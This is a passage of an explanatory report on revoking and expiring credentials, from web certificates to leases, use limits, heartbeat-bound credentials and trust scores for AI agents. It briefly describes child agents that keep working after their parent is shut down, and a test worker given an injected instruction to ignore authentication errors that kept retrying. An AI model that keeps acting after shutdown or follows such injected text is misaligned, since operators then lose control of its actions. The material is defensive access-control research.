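Another of Salesforce's new rules does more to protect active connections. Each time a program exchanges its refresh token, it receives a new one and the old one stops working, so a thief and the real program cannot both keep using copies of the same token. If the program makes the next exchange, the thief's copy becomes useless. If the thief does, the program's next attempt fails, which can alert the vendor. But on an abandoned connection, the program makes no further attempt, so the thief can keep exchanging the token without causing that failure, and each exchange restarts the 30-day idle limit.

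## Web certificates: from revocation lists to short lifetimes

The web had the problem of stale trust long before AI agents did. A browser must decide in a fraction of a second whether to trust a server it may never have contacted, based on a certificate that may have become outdated since an issuer signed it. Engineers spent years looking for better ways to revoke certificates, but they are now making certificates expire sooner instead.

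### What a certificate vouches for

Suppose patients book appointments at clinic.example. To get a certificate, the clinic's server creates a private key and a matching public key. It sends the public key to a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to issue certificates. The authority gives the server a random number to publish on the website or in the domain's address records, which only someone who controls the domain can do. The authority then signs the certificate, which states that the public key belongs to clinic.example between two dates.

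The patient's browser is the verifier. It checks the issuer's signature, the name and the dates, and requires the server to prove that it holds the private key. It can do this without contacting the issuer. A basic certificate is not evidence that its holder is honest, since a fraudster who registers clinic-bookings.example can get a valid one for that name.

The statement can become false before its end date. A thief may copy the private key, or the clinic may sell the domain. The issuer can then revoke the certificate, but it can't change the copies already in use. As Huston (2026) explains in *Revocation*, the only record of a revocation is an entry in a separate list, and a browser that never checks the list will keep accepting the certificate.

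### Lists, queries and stapled answers

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, a signed file of revoked certificates' serial numbers that the issuer republishes at intervals. In April 2026, Huston examined one from Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer. It had 1,562 entries and was valid for nine days, so a browser that had just downloaded it might not learn of a new revocation for that long.

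Lists can also be large. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that the list for the median certificate was 51 KB, while the largest, from Apple, was 76 MB. A browser would have to download the whole list to check one certificate, while the patient waited for the page.

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser checks a single certificate instead of downloading a revocation list. It sends the issuer the certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually in under 1 KB. But the query still delays the page and reveals to the issuer which site the user is visiting. It also puts a heavy load on issuers. Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion queries a month at the start of 2025. The answers may also be out of date, because issuers can prepare them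 in advance and browsers can reuse them. In Huston's example, an answer was valid for seven days.

With stapling, the website fetches the signed answer itself and attaches it to the certificate. This spares the patient the wait for the issuer and keeps the issuer from learning who visits the site. But a thief who impersonates the clinic can leave the answer off, unless the certificate carries a "must-staple" flag that tells browsers to require one. Site owners also have to turn stapling on. In March 2015, Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates were used exclusively on servers that supported stapling.

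### When no answer arrives

When a status query gets no reply, the browser must either connect without the check or refuse the connection. If it refuses, a fault at the issuer blocks visitors from a site that is working normally. In 2018, about 1.7% of queries failed at the network level and roughly another 2% returned an unusable answer, so a browser that refused in every such case would have failed on about one query in 27. An attacker could also take thousands of sites offline at once by overloading one issuer's status server.

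If the browser accepts the certificate when it gets no answer, the check does little to stop an attacker who has stolen the clinic's key. To impersonate the clinic, the attacker usually has to get between the patient and the real site, perhaps by running the Wi-Fi in a café. From there the attacker can also block the status query, so the browser accepts the certificate and loads the false site.

Browser makers mostly chose to accept. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, called online checking "useless" in 2014 because it slows every connection without stopping attacks. By then, Chrome had stopped making OCSP queries for ordinary certificates. Liu and colleagues disagreed, arguing that refusing would warn users of a real risk and push unreliable issuers to improve, and that issuers could spread their answers across many servers to withstand attacks. This is plausible, but the first browser to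 refuse would have looked broken to its users, who could switch to a more lenient one.

### Lists inside the browser

Google instead chose to send revocations to Chrome before anyone visited a site. Its software collects issuers' lists, selects some entries and delivers them with Chrome's updates. An attacker in the café can't block a list that is already on the patient's laptop. The list's weakness is that it omits most revocations. On the blog ImperialViolet (2014), Langley described the result as "daily lists of some high-value revocations". Google capped the file at 250 KB, and Liu and colleagues found that it held 41,105 of the 11.5 million revocations they had collected, or about 0.35%. It included only 41 of the 392 revocations for the 1,000 most popular sites.

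Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tried to include every revocation by compressing the data. The original design of its system, CRLite, uses a filter, a compact table that flags every revoked certificate but also some good ones by mistake. Browsers require issuers to enter certificates in public logs, so Mozilla can run all the logged certificates through the filter in advance and find the mistakes. It puts those into a second filter, corrects that filter's mistakes with a third, and continues until none remain.

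In 2024, a more compact successor covered 8.7 million revoked certificates in a 7 MB download. Ordinary lists of the same certificates would take up about 330 MB, at the 38 bytes per entry that Liu and colleagues measured. *Let's Revoke*, by Smith, Dickinson and Seamons, proposed another compact format, which numbers the certificates and uses the bit at each certificate's number to record whether it is revoked.

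Firefox switched its desktop users to CRLite in 2025 and stopped using OCSP for basic certificates. With CRLite, the browser has revocation data before it needs it, which should avoid the missing-answer dilemma. In April 2026, Huston tested browsers by obtaining a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoking it the same day, confirming that it was on the issuer's list, and waiting 48 hours. Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still loaded the site. The test covered only one certificate, so it can't show how often browsers miss a revocation. Chrome's result is unsurprising because its list still covered only about 1% of revocations in 2025. Firefox's is harder to explain, and Huston could not work out what would have put the certificate on any of the browsers' lists.

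### Who decides how fresh the evidence must be

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that revocation lists let the wrong party decide how recent the information must be. An issuer that publishes a list every week has decided that week-old information is good enough, but the verifier suffers if that information is wrong. Rivest gives the example of an electronic badge reader on the door of a sensitive room. The reader might require proof from the past day that a person still works for the company, which a weekly list can't provide.

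Rivest therefore proposed that the verifier set the age limit and that whoever wants to be trusted supply the evidence. The simplest evidence is a newer certificate. An employee who lost their job yesterday can't get one, so the door stays shut without anyone having to publish a revocation. An attacker also can't get in by blocking messages, because the employee has to obtain the proof before arriving and the door doesn't open without it.

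Some decisions don't need such recent proof, so Rivest suggested giving each certificate three dates. The certificate would be definitely good from the first to the second and probably good from the second to the third, after which nobody should accept it. A verifier with little at stake could accept a certificate in its "probable" period, while a more careful verifier could require the holder to get a newer one.

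Stolen keys needed separate treatment because an issuer may not know that a key has been stolen. Rivest imagined bureaus that would collect reports of compromised keys and issue "certificates of health" for keys with no such reports. A bureau could certify only that it had received no report, so a stolen key could still get a certificate if nobody had noticed the theft.

McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A Response to "Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?"*, replied that many of the faults Rivest found came from the settings he assumed rather than from lists themselves. They compared three settings and found that in some, lists were the most efficient way to distribute revocations. They also questioned who bears the risk, arguing that a shopper who sends a card number to a false website usually has limited liability for the loss, while the real merchant's reputation suffers.

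Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, answered that neither the merchant nor the issuer can enforce an age limit, because only the verifier is present when the decision is made. An insurer who covers the shopper's losses can require proof afterwards that the shopper followed its rules. They wrote the verifier's rule as a simple test:

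$$t_{\text{confirmed}} \ge t_{\text{now}} - d$$

Here *d* is the maximum age the verifier will accept, and $t_{\text{confirmed}}$ is when the issuer last confirmed the certificate. A badge reader might set *d* to one day. A browser that never checks for revocation effectively sets *d* to infinity.

Li and Feigenbaum partly agreed with McDaniel and Rubin about revocation lists. A company's internal server that checks thousands of employees can download one list and use it all day. A shopper's browser visits many sites with different issuers, and would have to download a long list from each issuer to check a handful of certificates. Rivest's argument is stronger for the public web, but browser makers set the limits for everyone, and shoppers never came to set *d* for themselves.

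### What happened after Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. Those parts could include the private key, and an affected site couldn't tell whether anyone had taken it. Hundreds of thousands of site owners therefore had a reason to revoke their certificates.

Liu and colleagues used 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015 to find about 5.1 million valid website certificates. They checked issuers' revocation lists every day for six months. Before Heartbleed, just over 1% of unexpired certificates were revoked. By March 2015 the figure was over 8%, mostly because of Heartbleed.

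But many more certificates should have been revoked. An earlier measurement that Liu and colleagues cite found that, a month after the disclosure, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked had done so. Some who did revoke kept using the old certificate on at least one server. Revoking could also cost money. StartCom, for example, issued certificates for free but charged $24.90 to revoke one.

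Liu and colleagues built 244 test cases to see whether browsers detected revoked certificates, and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No desktop browser passed every test with its default settings, and no mobile browser checked for revocation at all. The researchers describe a stalemate in which site owners see no point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely check, and browser makers see no point in checking because owners rarely revoke. Expiry avoids this stalemate because every browser already checks certificate dates.

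### Certificates left with former owners

A key can end up with the wrong party without being stolen. If the clinic sells clinic.example, it still has the old private key and a certificate that browsers accept. If a hosting company manages the clinic's certificate and the clinic moves to another host, the old company still has the key. Neither case involves a mistake or an attack, so nobody has an obvious reason to revoke the certificate.

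*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) estimates how common stale certificates are by comparing 5 billion certificates from the public logs with issuers' revocation lists, registration records for .com and .net domains, and daily scans of domain address records. The researchers then simulated shorter lifetimes by giving the stale certificates earlier end dates and counting the days of stale trust that would remain.

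| How the key ended up with the wrong party | Domains newly affected per day | Median time the certificate stayed valid | Fewer stale days with a 90-day limit | Fewer stale days with a 45-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the key without permission | 347 | 398 days | 75% | 90% |
| The domain changed hands | 1,214 | 90 days | 87% | 97% |
| The site left Cloudflare, which managed its certificate | 7,722 | 300 days | 75% | 98% |

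The daily counts are probably too low. The study missed domains that one owner transferred directly to another, and Cloudflare was the only provider whose certificates the researchers could easily identify. The counts measure opportunities for abuse, and the researchers had no data on whether anyone had abused a stale certificate. Cloudflare has no evident interest in impersonating its former customers. The researchers did find signs of malicious activity by the previous owner in about 1% of a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed hands. According to the Internet Society, 61 of the top 1,000 sites were affected.

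Shorter lifetimes prevent a larger share of the stale certificates from domain sales than from compromised keys. With a 90-day limit, up to 56% of the stale certificates from domain sales would have expired before the sale. Only about 1% of those from compromised keys would have expired before the compromise, because nearly all the recorded compromises came early in a certificate's life. The limit would still have ended the thief's access sooner. One breach at the issuer and hosting company GoDaddy accounts for over 65% of these compromises, so the 1% may not be typical.

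The savings are upper limits, because Ma and colleagues assumed that nobody would renew the stale certificates, and automatic renewal could extend some of them. A former host might fail a new check of who controls the domain, but at the time issuers could reuse an old check for up to 398 days, so a certificate could be stale on the day it was issued.

### The move to 47 days

In *Stale TLS Certificates* (2024), Ma presented the results to the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on rules for certificates. The Forum had argued about short lifetimes for years. In 2015, Robin Alden of the issuer Comodo accused critics of wanting to discard revocation merely because it was imperfect. Smith rejected this as a misrepresentation in *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot* (2015).

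In April 2025 the Forum voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. By 2029 issuers will also have to recheck who controls a domain if their last check is more than 10 days old. This will greatly shorten the time in which a former host can still renew a certificate.

Let's Encrypt has gone further. It shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and planned to start moving from 90-day to 45-day certificates in May 2026. Since January 2026, any site owner has been able to request a certificate that lasts about six days. Langley proposed a similar system in 2011, in which certificates last a few days and the issuer "revokes" one by declining to renew it. Revoking a six-day certificate adds little because it expires before some browsers would fetch a new copy of a nine-day revocation list.

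Huston sees little benefit in the cut to 45 days. Attackers now break in and take what they want within minutes or hours, so a stolen key that works for 45 days is about as useful to them as one that works for 90. His objection is fair for theft, and the attack on Drift's customers supports it. But the former owners and hosts in Ma and colleagues' study pose a different risk, because most of them have no immediate plan to misuse the key. The danger grows the longer they hold it, and a 45-day limit removes most of that time.

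### The price of constant renewal

Short lifetimes make websites depend on software that renews certificates automatically. The table assumes the software replaces a certificate once two thirds of its lifetime has passed, which leaves the last third for fixing a failed renewal.

| Maximum lifetime | Applies from | Renewals per year | Days left to fix a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | September 2020 | 1 or 2 | 133 |
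| 200 days | 15 March 2026 | about 3 | 67 |
| 100 days | 15 March 2027 | 5 or 6 | 33 |
| 47 days | 15 March 2029 | about 12 | 16 |
| 6 days | Optional | about 91 | 2 |

An organisation with 1,000 certificates would have to renew about 32 a day under the 47-day limit, which is too many to do by hand. Shorter lifetimes also mean that an unnoticed fault in the renewal software causes an outage sooner. Microsoft's failure to renew a certificate in August 2026 cut Outlook users off from their mail. With a six-day certificate, such a failure on a Friday could take a site down by Sunday. Short outages at the issuer are less of a problem, since, as Langley pointed out, an issuer can be offline for six hours without affecting any site even if certificates last only a few days. Choosing a lifetime therefore means weighing the renewal work and the risk of outages against the time that a bad certificate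 stays in use.

Long lifetimes cause another problem when an issuer has to revoke many certificates at once. In July 2024 the issuer DigiCert found that it had been leaving an underscore out of some of its domain checks since 2019. Probably no one had exploited the error, but the Forum's rules required DigiCert to revoke about 83,000 certificates, belonging to some 6,800 customers, within 24 hours. Some customers ran critical infrastructure and couldn't replace their certificates in time. One obtained a court order to delay the revocation, and DigiCert gave others several more days.

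In 2020, after a bug affected its checks, Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke over 3 million certificates, but it revoked only 1.7 million. Nearly all certificates affected by such a bug belong to their rightful owners, so revoking all of them risks revoking far more than necessary, while sparing some leaves certificates in use that the issuer can't fully vouch for. Short lifetimes make this choice easier, because sites that already renew automatically can replace a certificate early with little trouble, and a faulty certificate that nobody revokes expires within weeks.

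### What carries over to agents

The most useful feature for agents is the end date, because a verifier needs only a clock to check it. If Pilot Protocol added an end date to each tie, both agents would drop the tie on the same day, even if the registry was down or a revocation notice was lost.

Rivest's rule also suits agents, which can fetch fresh proof without bothering anyone. The clinic's calendar server might accept week-old proof when the billing agent asks to see free appointments, but require proof from the past hour before it cancels an operation. Refusing a request for lack of fresh proof would often do less harm than it does on the web, because an agent can wait and try again, whereas a patient who sees an error page may give up. This doesn't hold for urgent work, such as ordering blood for a patient in surgery.

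Renewal is harder to apply to AI agents. A website certificate covers a narrow claim, which software can retest in seconds by asking the server to publish a number. The equivalent test for the billing agent would show only that it still holds its private key. Its software and purpose are much harder to check automatically.

Many agents can avoid the missing-answer dilemma, which arises on the web because the issuer and the verifier are different organisations. When the clinic's calendar server both issues and checks a token, it can cancel the token in its own records and refuse the next request. The dilemma returns when an agent shows its credentials to another company's server, which has to find out whether the issuer has revoked them.

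The web's reforms also relied on central control that most agent networks lack. A few browser makers can refuse any certificate that breaks the Forum's rules, so a Forum vote changes practice across the web. Public logs of certificates made CRLite and the study of stale certificates possible. Pilot's registry could impose a maximum lifetime on ties in its own network, but nobody could impose one on all the tokens, keys and allowlists through which agents trust one another.

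That control has its own dangers. *Revocation* (Huston and Damas, 2022) describes reports that the issuer Thawte had revoked certificates for Russian banks' websites, amid speculation that this was a form of sanction. An issuer that can cut off a bank for a technical fault can also do so for political reasons, and when lifetimes are short, it can do so by refusing to renew the bank's certificate.

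Large issuers are also hard to remove. In 2011, attackers obtained false certificates from both DigiNotar and Comodo. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt, but continued to trust Comodo. The Comodo breach was much smaller, which may be enough to explain the difference, but removing Comodo would also have cut users off from a significant part of the web. If an agent network relied on one large issuer, revoking that issuer would be just as hard.

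## Time limits, use limits and instant withdrawal compared

Issuers and browser makers voted for 47-day certificates. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have calculated how long time limits should be, first for file servers and network connections and recently for AI agents.

### Leases

Many workstations of the 1980s had no disk and read their files from a shared server. A workstation could save time by keeping its own copy of a file, but the copy went out of date when someone changed the original. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed that the server attach to each copy a lease that gives the holder certain rights for a limited time. With a 10-second lease, the workstation can use its copy for 10 seconds without checking whether it is current, because the server won't change the file in that time without the workstation's consent. If the workstation has crashed and can't consent,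 the server makes the change after the lease runs out.

An issuer can revoke an agent's grant early without the agent's consent. But if the revocation notice never reaches the verifier, the issuer, like the file server, has to wait for the grant to expire.

Short leases mean more renewals. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and each lease lasts *t* seconds, the share of reads for which it must contact the server is roughly

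$$\frac{1}{1 + Rt}$$

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on one workstation recompiling a program, so a 10-second lease removed about 90% of the checks. Server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than it would have been with leases that never ended. A longer lease could save very little more traffic and would lengthen the wait after a crash.

An agent that makes requests less often needs a longer lease to get the same saving. The clinic's billing agent, which makes 40 requests spread evenly over a day, would need a lease of about five hours. Longer leases also help when renewals are slow. Gray and Cheriton calculated that, on a network with a 100-millisecond round trip, a 10-second lease would slow responses by 10.1% compared with a permanent lease, and a 30-second lease would slow them by 3.6%.

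A workstation could avoid these delays by renewing its leases before it needed them, but an idle workstation would then keep renewing leases for files that nobody was reading. Tray.ai's background refreshing similarly keeps abandoned connections active.

### Adding a removal message to a timeout

Network engineers face a similar choice when one machine keeps a record on behalf of another, such as a reservation of network capacity. Under "hard state", the receiver keeps the record until it gets a removal message from the sender. Under "soft state", the sender refreshes the record at intervals, and the receiver deletes it if the refreshes stop. *A Comparison of Hard-State and Soft-State Signaling Protocols* (Ji, Ge and colleagues, 2003) compares these two designs and several mixtures of them.

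Feldmann's *State* explains their model for students. The model has one sender, one receiver and one record. At any moment the two sides may hold the same version, they may hold different versions, or only one may have the record. The model uses the rates of movement between these conditions to calculate the fraction of time the two sides don't match and the number of messages they send. In the main example, a record lasts 30 minutes on average and changes every 20 seconds. The sender refreshes it every 5 seconds, the receiver deletes it after 15 seconds without a refresh, and the network loses 2% of messages.

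Adding a removal message to the timeout made the two sides agree more of the time, with little extra traffic. Arithmetic with the same settings shows why. In 30 minutes the sender sends about 360 refreshes and 90 updates, and the removal message adds only one more. When the receiver relies on the timeout alone, it keeps a dead record for up to 15 seconds. A removal message limits that wait to the 2% of cases where the message is lost, so the average delay is at most 0.3 seconds plus the message's travel time.

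Pilot Protocol has a removal message but no timeout, so if the message is lost, a partner's record can stay wrong indefinitely. RSVP, the internet's standard for reserving capacity, has both a removal message and a timeout, according to *2.3 Soft State* in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia.

In Feldmann's account of the model, the best timeout was about twice the refresh interval. A timeout shorter than the interval deletes records that are still in use, and one much longer than twice the interval leaves too many dead records.

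Lui, Misra and Rubenstein, in *On the Robustness of Soft State Protocols*, objected that such comparisons assume engineers know the conditions in advance. They agreed that a well-tuned hard-state design always performs better in known conditions, but found that soft state handles unexpected conditions better. In one of their models, attackers open connections to a server and leave without closing them. The server receives no removal message, so only a timeout can free the space. When attackers accounted for 10% of traffic, a server with a timeout ten times the length of a normal session turned away close to 30% of requests. With a timeout of a tenth of a session, it turned away far fewer, even when attackers accounted for 30% of traffic. A stolen agent credential is similar because the thief has no reason to report the theft.

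### Counting requests instead of seconds

If it takes 60 seconds to cut off a person who makes one request a second, 60 requests get through. An agent can make thousands in the same time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, by Vladyslav Parakhin of the identity company Okta, therefore compares ways of ending access by how many requests an agent can still make after the issuer revokes its credential. It compares them in a simulation that measures time in ticks, which could each stand for 10 milliseconds or a second.

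In the main scenario, one agent updates sales records at a rate of *v* = 100 requests a tick, and the issuer revokes its credential at the start. The simulation tries four methods:

| Method | Setting | Most requests after revocation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | The notice takes *d* = 5 ticks to arrive | $v \cdot d$ | 500 |
| Periodic checks | A check every *k* = 23 ticks, with a delay of *d* = 1 tick | $v \cdot (d + k)$ | 2,400 |
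| Fixed lifetime | The credential lasts *T* = 60 ticks | $v \cdot T$ | 6,000 |
| Use limit | The credential covers *n* = 50 requests | $n$ | 50 |

The second row is based on a shorter delay than the first. With the first row's 5-tick delay, periodic checks would have let through up to 2,800 requests.

With a use limit of *n* requests, an agent can make at most *n* more requests after the issuer revokes its credential. If it has already used *j* of them, it can make at most *n* − *j* more before it has to ask for a new credential, which the issuer refuses. A faster agent reaches that refusal sooner but gets no extra requests, and the limit works even if every revocation notice is lost.

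The proof depends on an accurate count of requests. The simulated agents stop when their requests run out, but a hijacked agent could ignore its own count, so the verifier has to do the counting. If four servers accept the same credential, they need to share one count, or the agent could make 50 requests to each.

Parakhin puts the overhead at 1/*n*, so 2% of requests need a renewal when *n* is 50 and 10% when *n* is 10. The overhead in time can be much larger. If an ordinary request takes 10 milliseconds and a renewal takes 100, then 50 requests take half a second and the renewal adds 20% to that time.

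Most of the 120-fold gap between the last two rows comes from the chosen settings. At 100 requests a tick, a 60-tick lifetime allows 6,000 uses, and a 50-use limit runs out in half a tick. The 50-use limit lets through 120 times fewer requests but needs 120 times as many renewals. Counting uses does have an advantage when the agent's speed changes. If an attacker makes the agent work ten times as fast, the 60-tick lifetime lets through 60,000 requests, while the use limit still lets through 50.

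Results in the other two scenarios also depend heavily on their settings. In a slower one, with ten agents at a bank, the use limit did no better than the fixed lifetime. Revoked agents made 32.3 requests on average under the use limit, 29.9 under the fixed lifetime and 14.9 with immediate notice. The fixed lifetime did well partly by luck, since the issuer revoked access 20 ticks before the credentials were due to expire. In the third scenario, agents suddenly sped up and a falling trust score triggered the revocation. The use limit let through 16 requests and the fixed lifetime 2,951, but that lifetime was 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300, so the credentials never expired.

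In all 120 runs, no credential exceeded its limit. This helps check the formulas and the code, but the runs contain no real agents or attackers. The sales scenario has no randomness, so its results had to match the formulas.

A use limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten hijacked agents with 50 uses each can make 500 requests between them. Agents that copy themselves make this worse. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor inherits the full allowance, the pair can spend 200. Zhu and Wang propose dividing what remains of the original allowance between the successors.

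Fifty requests may also be enough for an attacker. As Parakhin acknowledges, they could choose the most damaging ones, and revocation doesn't erase what an agent has already read. The attackers who used Drift's tokens exported records in bulk, so they needed far fewer requests than someone copying one record at a time.

### Slow agents and dormant ties

A use limit is weakest when an agent makes few requests. If no revocation notice reaches the verifier, an agent that makes one request a day can keep using a 50-use credential for 50 days after the issuer revokes it. A forgotten token never reaches its limit, so anyone who finds it five years later can still make all the remaining requests.

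The table shows how long a revoked agent could keep working, and how many requests it could make, if it had just received a new credential:

| Requests per day | 50-use limit | 7-day lifetime | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 requests in 50 days | 7 requests in 7 days | 7 requests in 7 days |
| 40 | 50 requests in 30 hours | 280 requests in 7 days | 50 requests in 30 hours |
| 10,000 | 50 requests in 7 minutes | 70,000 requests in 7 days | 50 requests in 7 minutes |

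A use limit therefore does not end dormant ties, so an agent's credential also needs an end date. The two limits cover different risks, and having both adds little burden for a slow agent, which will usually reach the end date before it runs out of uses.

### Choosing a lifetime

Lui and colleagues find the best refresh interval by balancing the overhead of refreshing a record against the harm of leaving a dead one in place. A simpler formula of the same kind, which is not from their paper, gives a lifetime for an agent's grant. The rates in the example are assumed, not measured.

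Suppose a grant lasts *T* days and each renewal costs *c*. Renewals then cost *c*/*T* a day. Suppose also that attackers take over the agent at a rate of *r* times a day, and that each day of their access does harm *h*. A takeover is equally likely at any point in the grant's life, so on average half the lifetime remains and the harm is *hT*/2. The total cost per day is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{rhT}{2}$$

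A longer lifetime reduces the cost of renewals and increases the harm. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rh}}$$

One renewal counts as one unit of loss (*c* = 1). If attackers take over the agent about once in 1,000 days (*r* = 0.001) and each day of their access causes 50 units of loss (*h* = 50), the best lifetime is about 6.3 days.

Suppose someone promptly notices and revokes three quarters of the takeovers. Only the remaining quarter last until expiry, so *r* falls to 0.00025 and the best lifetime doubles to 12.6 days.

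| Lifetime | Daily cost with expiry only | Daily cost if revocation stops three quarters of takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 6.3 days | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 12.6 days | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 30 days | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 90 days | 2.26 | 0.57 |

Doubling the best lifetime raises the total cost by only 25%, so rough estimates of the rates are good enough. Because of the square root, an agent that could do 100 times as much harm needs a lifetime only ten times shorter, about 15 hours instead of 6.3 days. If software cuts the cost of each renewal by a factor of 1,000, the best lifetime for the original agent falls to under 5 hours. This helps explain why short-lived certificates became practical only once websites automated their renewals.

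The formula assumes that takeovers occur at a constant rate, that harm builds up evenly, and that a renewal check always stops the attacker. It also leaves out the risk that a renewal fails and interrupts legitimate work. If 1% of renewals failed and each failure cost 100 units, the effective cost of a renewal would double and the best lifetime would rise to about 9 days.

The assumption that harm builds up evenly over time is wrong for quick thefts like the one from Klue, so a six-day lifetime is hardly better than a 60-day one against them.

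The renewal check matters even more, because no lifetime helps if renewals catch no attackers. If each renewal catches only half of the attackers, the average takeover lasts three times as long. The best lifetime then drops to 3.7 days, and the daily cost at that lifetime is 0.55 instead of 0.32.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Software can renew credentials every few seconds. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026), of the security company SentinelOne, proposes a design for parent agents that hand work to child agents. Without this design, the children may keep working after an operator shuts down the parent, because their tokens can remain valid for up to an hour. Deochake calls such children "zombie agents".

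Under this design, the parent signs a short message, the heartbeat, every 10 seconds and sends it to its children. When a child asks a server for something, the server replies with a random number, and the child signs the number together with its latest heartbeat. The server then checks four things:

- The heartbeat is recent enough, which by default means no more than three intervals old.
- The parent's signature on the heartbeat is genuine.
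- The heartbeat comes from the parent named in the child's credential.
- The child's own signature is genuine.

The server needs only a clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key, so it doesn't have to contact the issuer. This is close to Rivest's proposal that whoever wants to be trusted should bring fresh evidence. To shut down the children, the operator stops the parent. The children's last heartbeat becomes too old within 40 seconds, and no one has to receive a revocation message. This also cuts off agents further down the chain of delegation.

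Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds at the default settings, which is 90 times shorter than a one-hour token but only about 8 times shorter than a five-minute certificate. In a test with shorter intervals, five workers running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, carried out software tasks. With ordinary OAuth tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after their parent stopped, and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. Another worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and kept trying, but the server refused all ten attempts. The check happens outside the model, so it hardly matters that the model is old.

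The 48 calls show that Parakhin's point about speed also applies to heartbeats. At about four calls a second, the default 40 seconds would allow 160 calls. A 50-use limit would not necessarily allow fewer, because five workers, each with its own credential, could make 250 in total.

A heartbeat proves that the parent is running, but not that it is trustworthy. If an attacker takes over the parent and nobody notices, the heartbeats continue. The total exposure is the time it takes to notice the takeover plus the 40 seconds. In the Drift case, 12 days passed between the first use of the stolen tokens and their revocation, so a faster shutdown would have made almost no difference. An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can keep making valid heartbeats even after the operator has stopped the parent. To end that, someone has to get a notice to every server, which the design tries to avoid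 relying on. Deochake proposes keeping the key in protected hardware.

Expiry also does not stop work that a server has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may authorise a long-running job that never checks the token again. If the billing agent schedules a batch of invoices for the evening and its credential expires at noon, the invoices may still go out.

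Clock errors are another weakness. If a server's clock is 30 seconds behind, old heartbeats look newer than they are, and a revoked child can keep working for 70 seconds. If the clock is ahead, the server rejects legitimate children. Gray and Cheriton's leases had a similar problem, since a workstation with a slow clock could keep using a lease after it had expired on the server.

The most serious drawback is the risk of an outage. A server can't distinguish a parent that an operator has shut down from one that has crashed or lost its connection, so it refuses the children either way. At the default settings, 40 seconds without heartbeats freezes all of a parent's children, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. If one of the children were ordering blood for a patient in surgery, restarting the parent's machine could block the order.

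Scattered message losses cause much less trouble. In a simulation of 100 children, servers refused only 0.15% of legitimate requests when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, because a child had to miss several in a row before being refused. But the simulation treated each loss as independent, whereas a crash stops every heartbeat at once. Sending heartbeats over two separate routes protects against a failed connection but not a failed parent.

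The parent can give its children signed heartbeats in advance, each valid from a set time, so that they can keep working if it crashes. Five minutes' worth would keep the children running through a short restart, but it would also let them run for about five minutes after an operator deliberately shut the parent down. At the test workers' pace, that is enough time for about 1,200 more tool calls. The operator could stop them sooner by replacing the parent's key, but only on servers that could be notified of the change.

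## Trust scores that forget old evidence

A trust score depends on an agent's record, whereas time limits, use limits and heartbeats end the agent's authority no matter how well it has worked. When a network gives access only to agents above a certain score, the formula for the score determines how fast a bad agent loses access and can regain it.

### Counting good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for online marketplaces that designers of agent networks still build on. It counts an agent's good outcomes, *r*, and bad outcomes, *s*, and estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good:

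$$\text{score} = \frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}$$

The extra 1 and 2 work like one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one. A newcomer therefore starts at 0.5, and an agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.8. The clinic's billing agent, with 38 correct requests out of 40, would score 0.93. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the counts. The score is the mean of that distribution.

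A trust score can count an outcome as partly good, and can give it more weight when more money is at stake. The weighting matters because people can build a good reputation and then use it to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other and by making honest sales first.

The plain formula assumes that each agent has a fixed success rate, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. A hijacked agent breaks that assumption. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both counts by a forgetting factor, λ, before they add each new outcome:

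$$r_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, r_{\text{old}} + g, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, s_{\text{old}} + b$$

For a good outcome, *g* is 1 and *b* is 0, and the reverse holds for a bad one. If λ is 1, every outcome keeps its full weight, and if λ is 0, only the latest outcome counts. If λ is 0.9, an outcome keeps about a third of its weight after ten newer ones, and the two counts together never exceed 10.

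### A betrayal, with and without forgetting

Jøsang and Ismail tried several forgetting factors on an agent with 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. The table shows the trust scores for that sequence with no forgetting and with λ = 0.9.

| Point in the sequence | Score without forgetting | Score with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| After 25 good outcomes | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| After 1 bad outcome | 0.93 | 0.82 |
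| After 3 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| After 7 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
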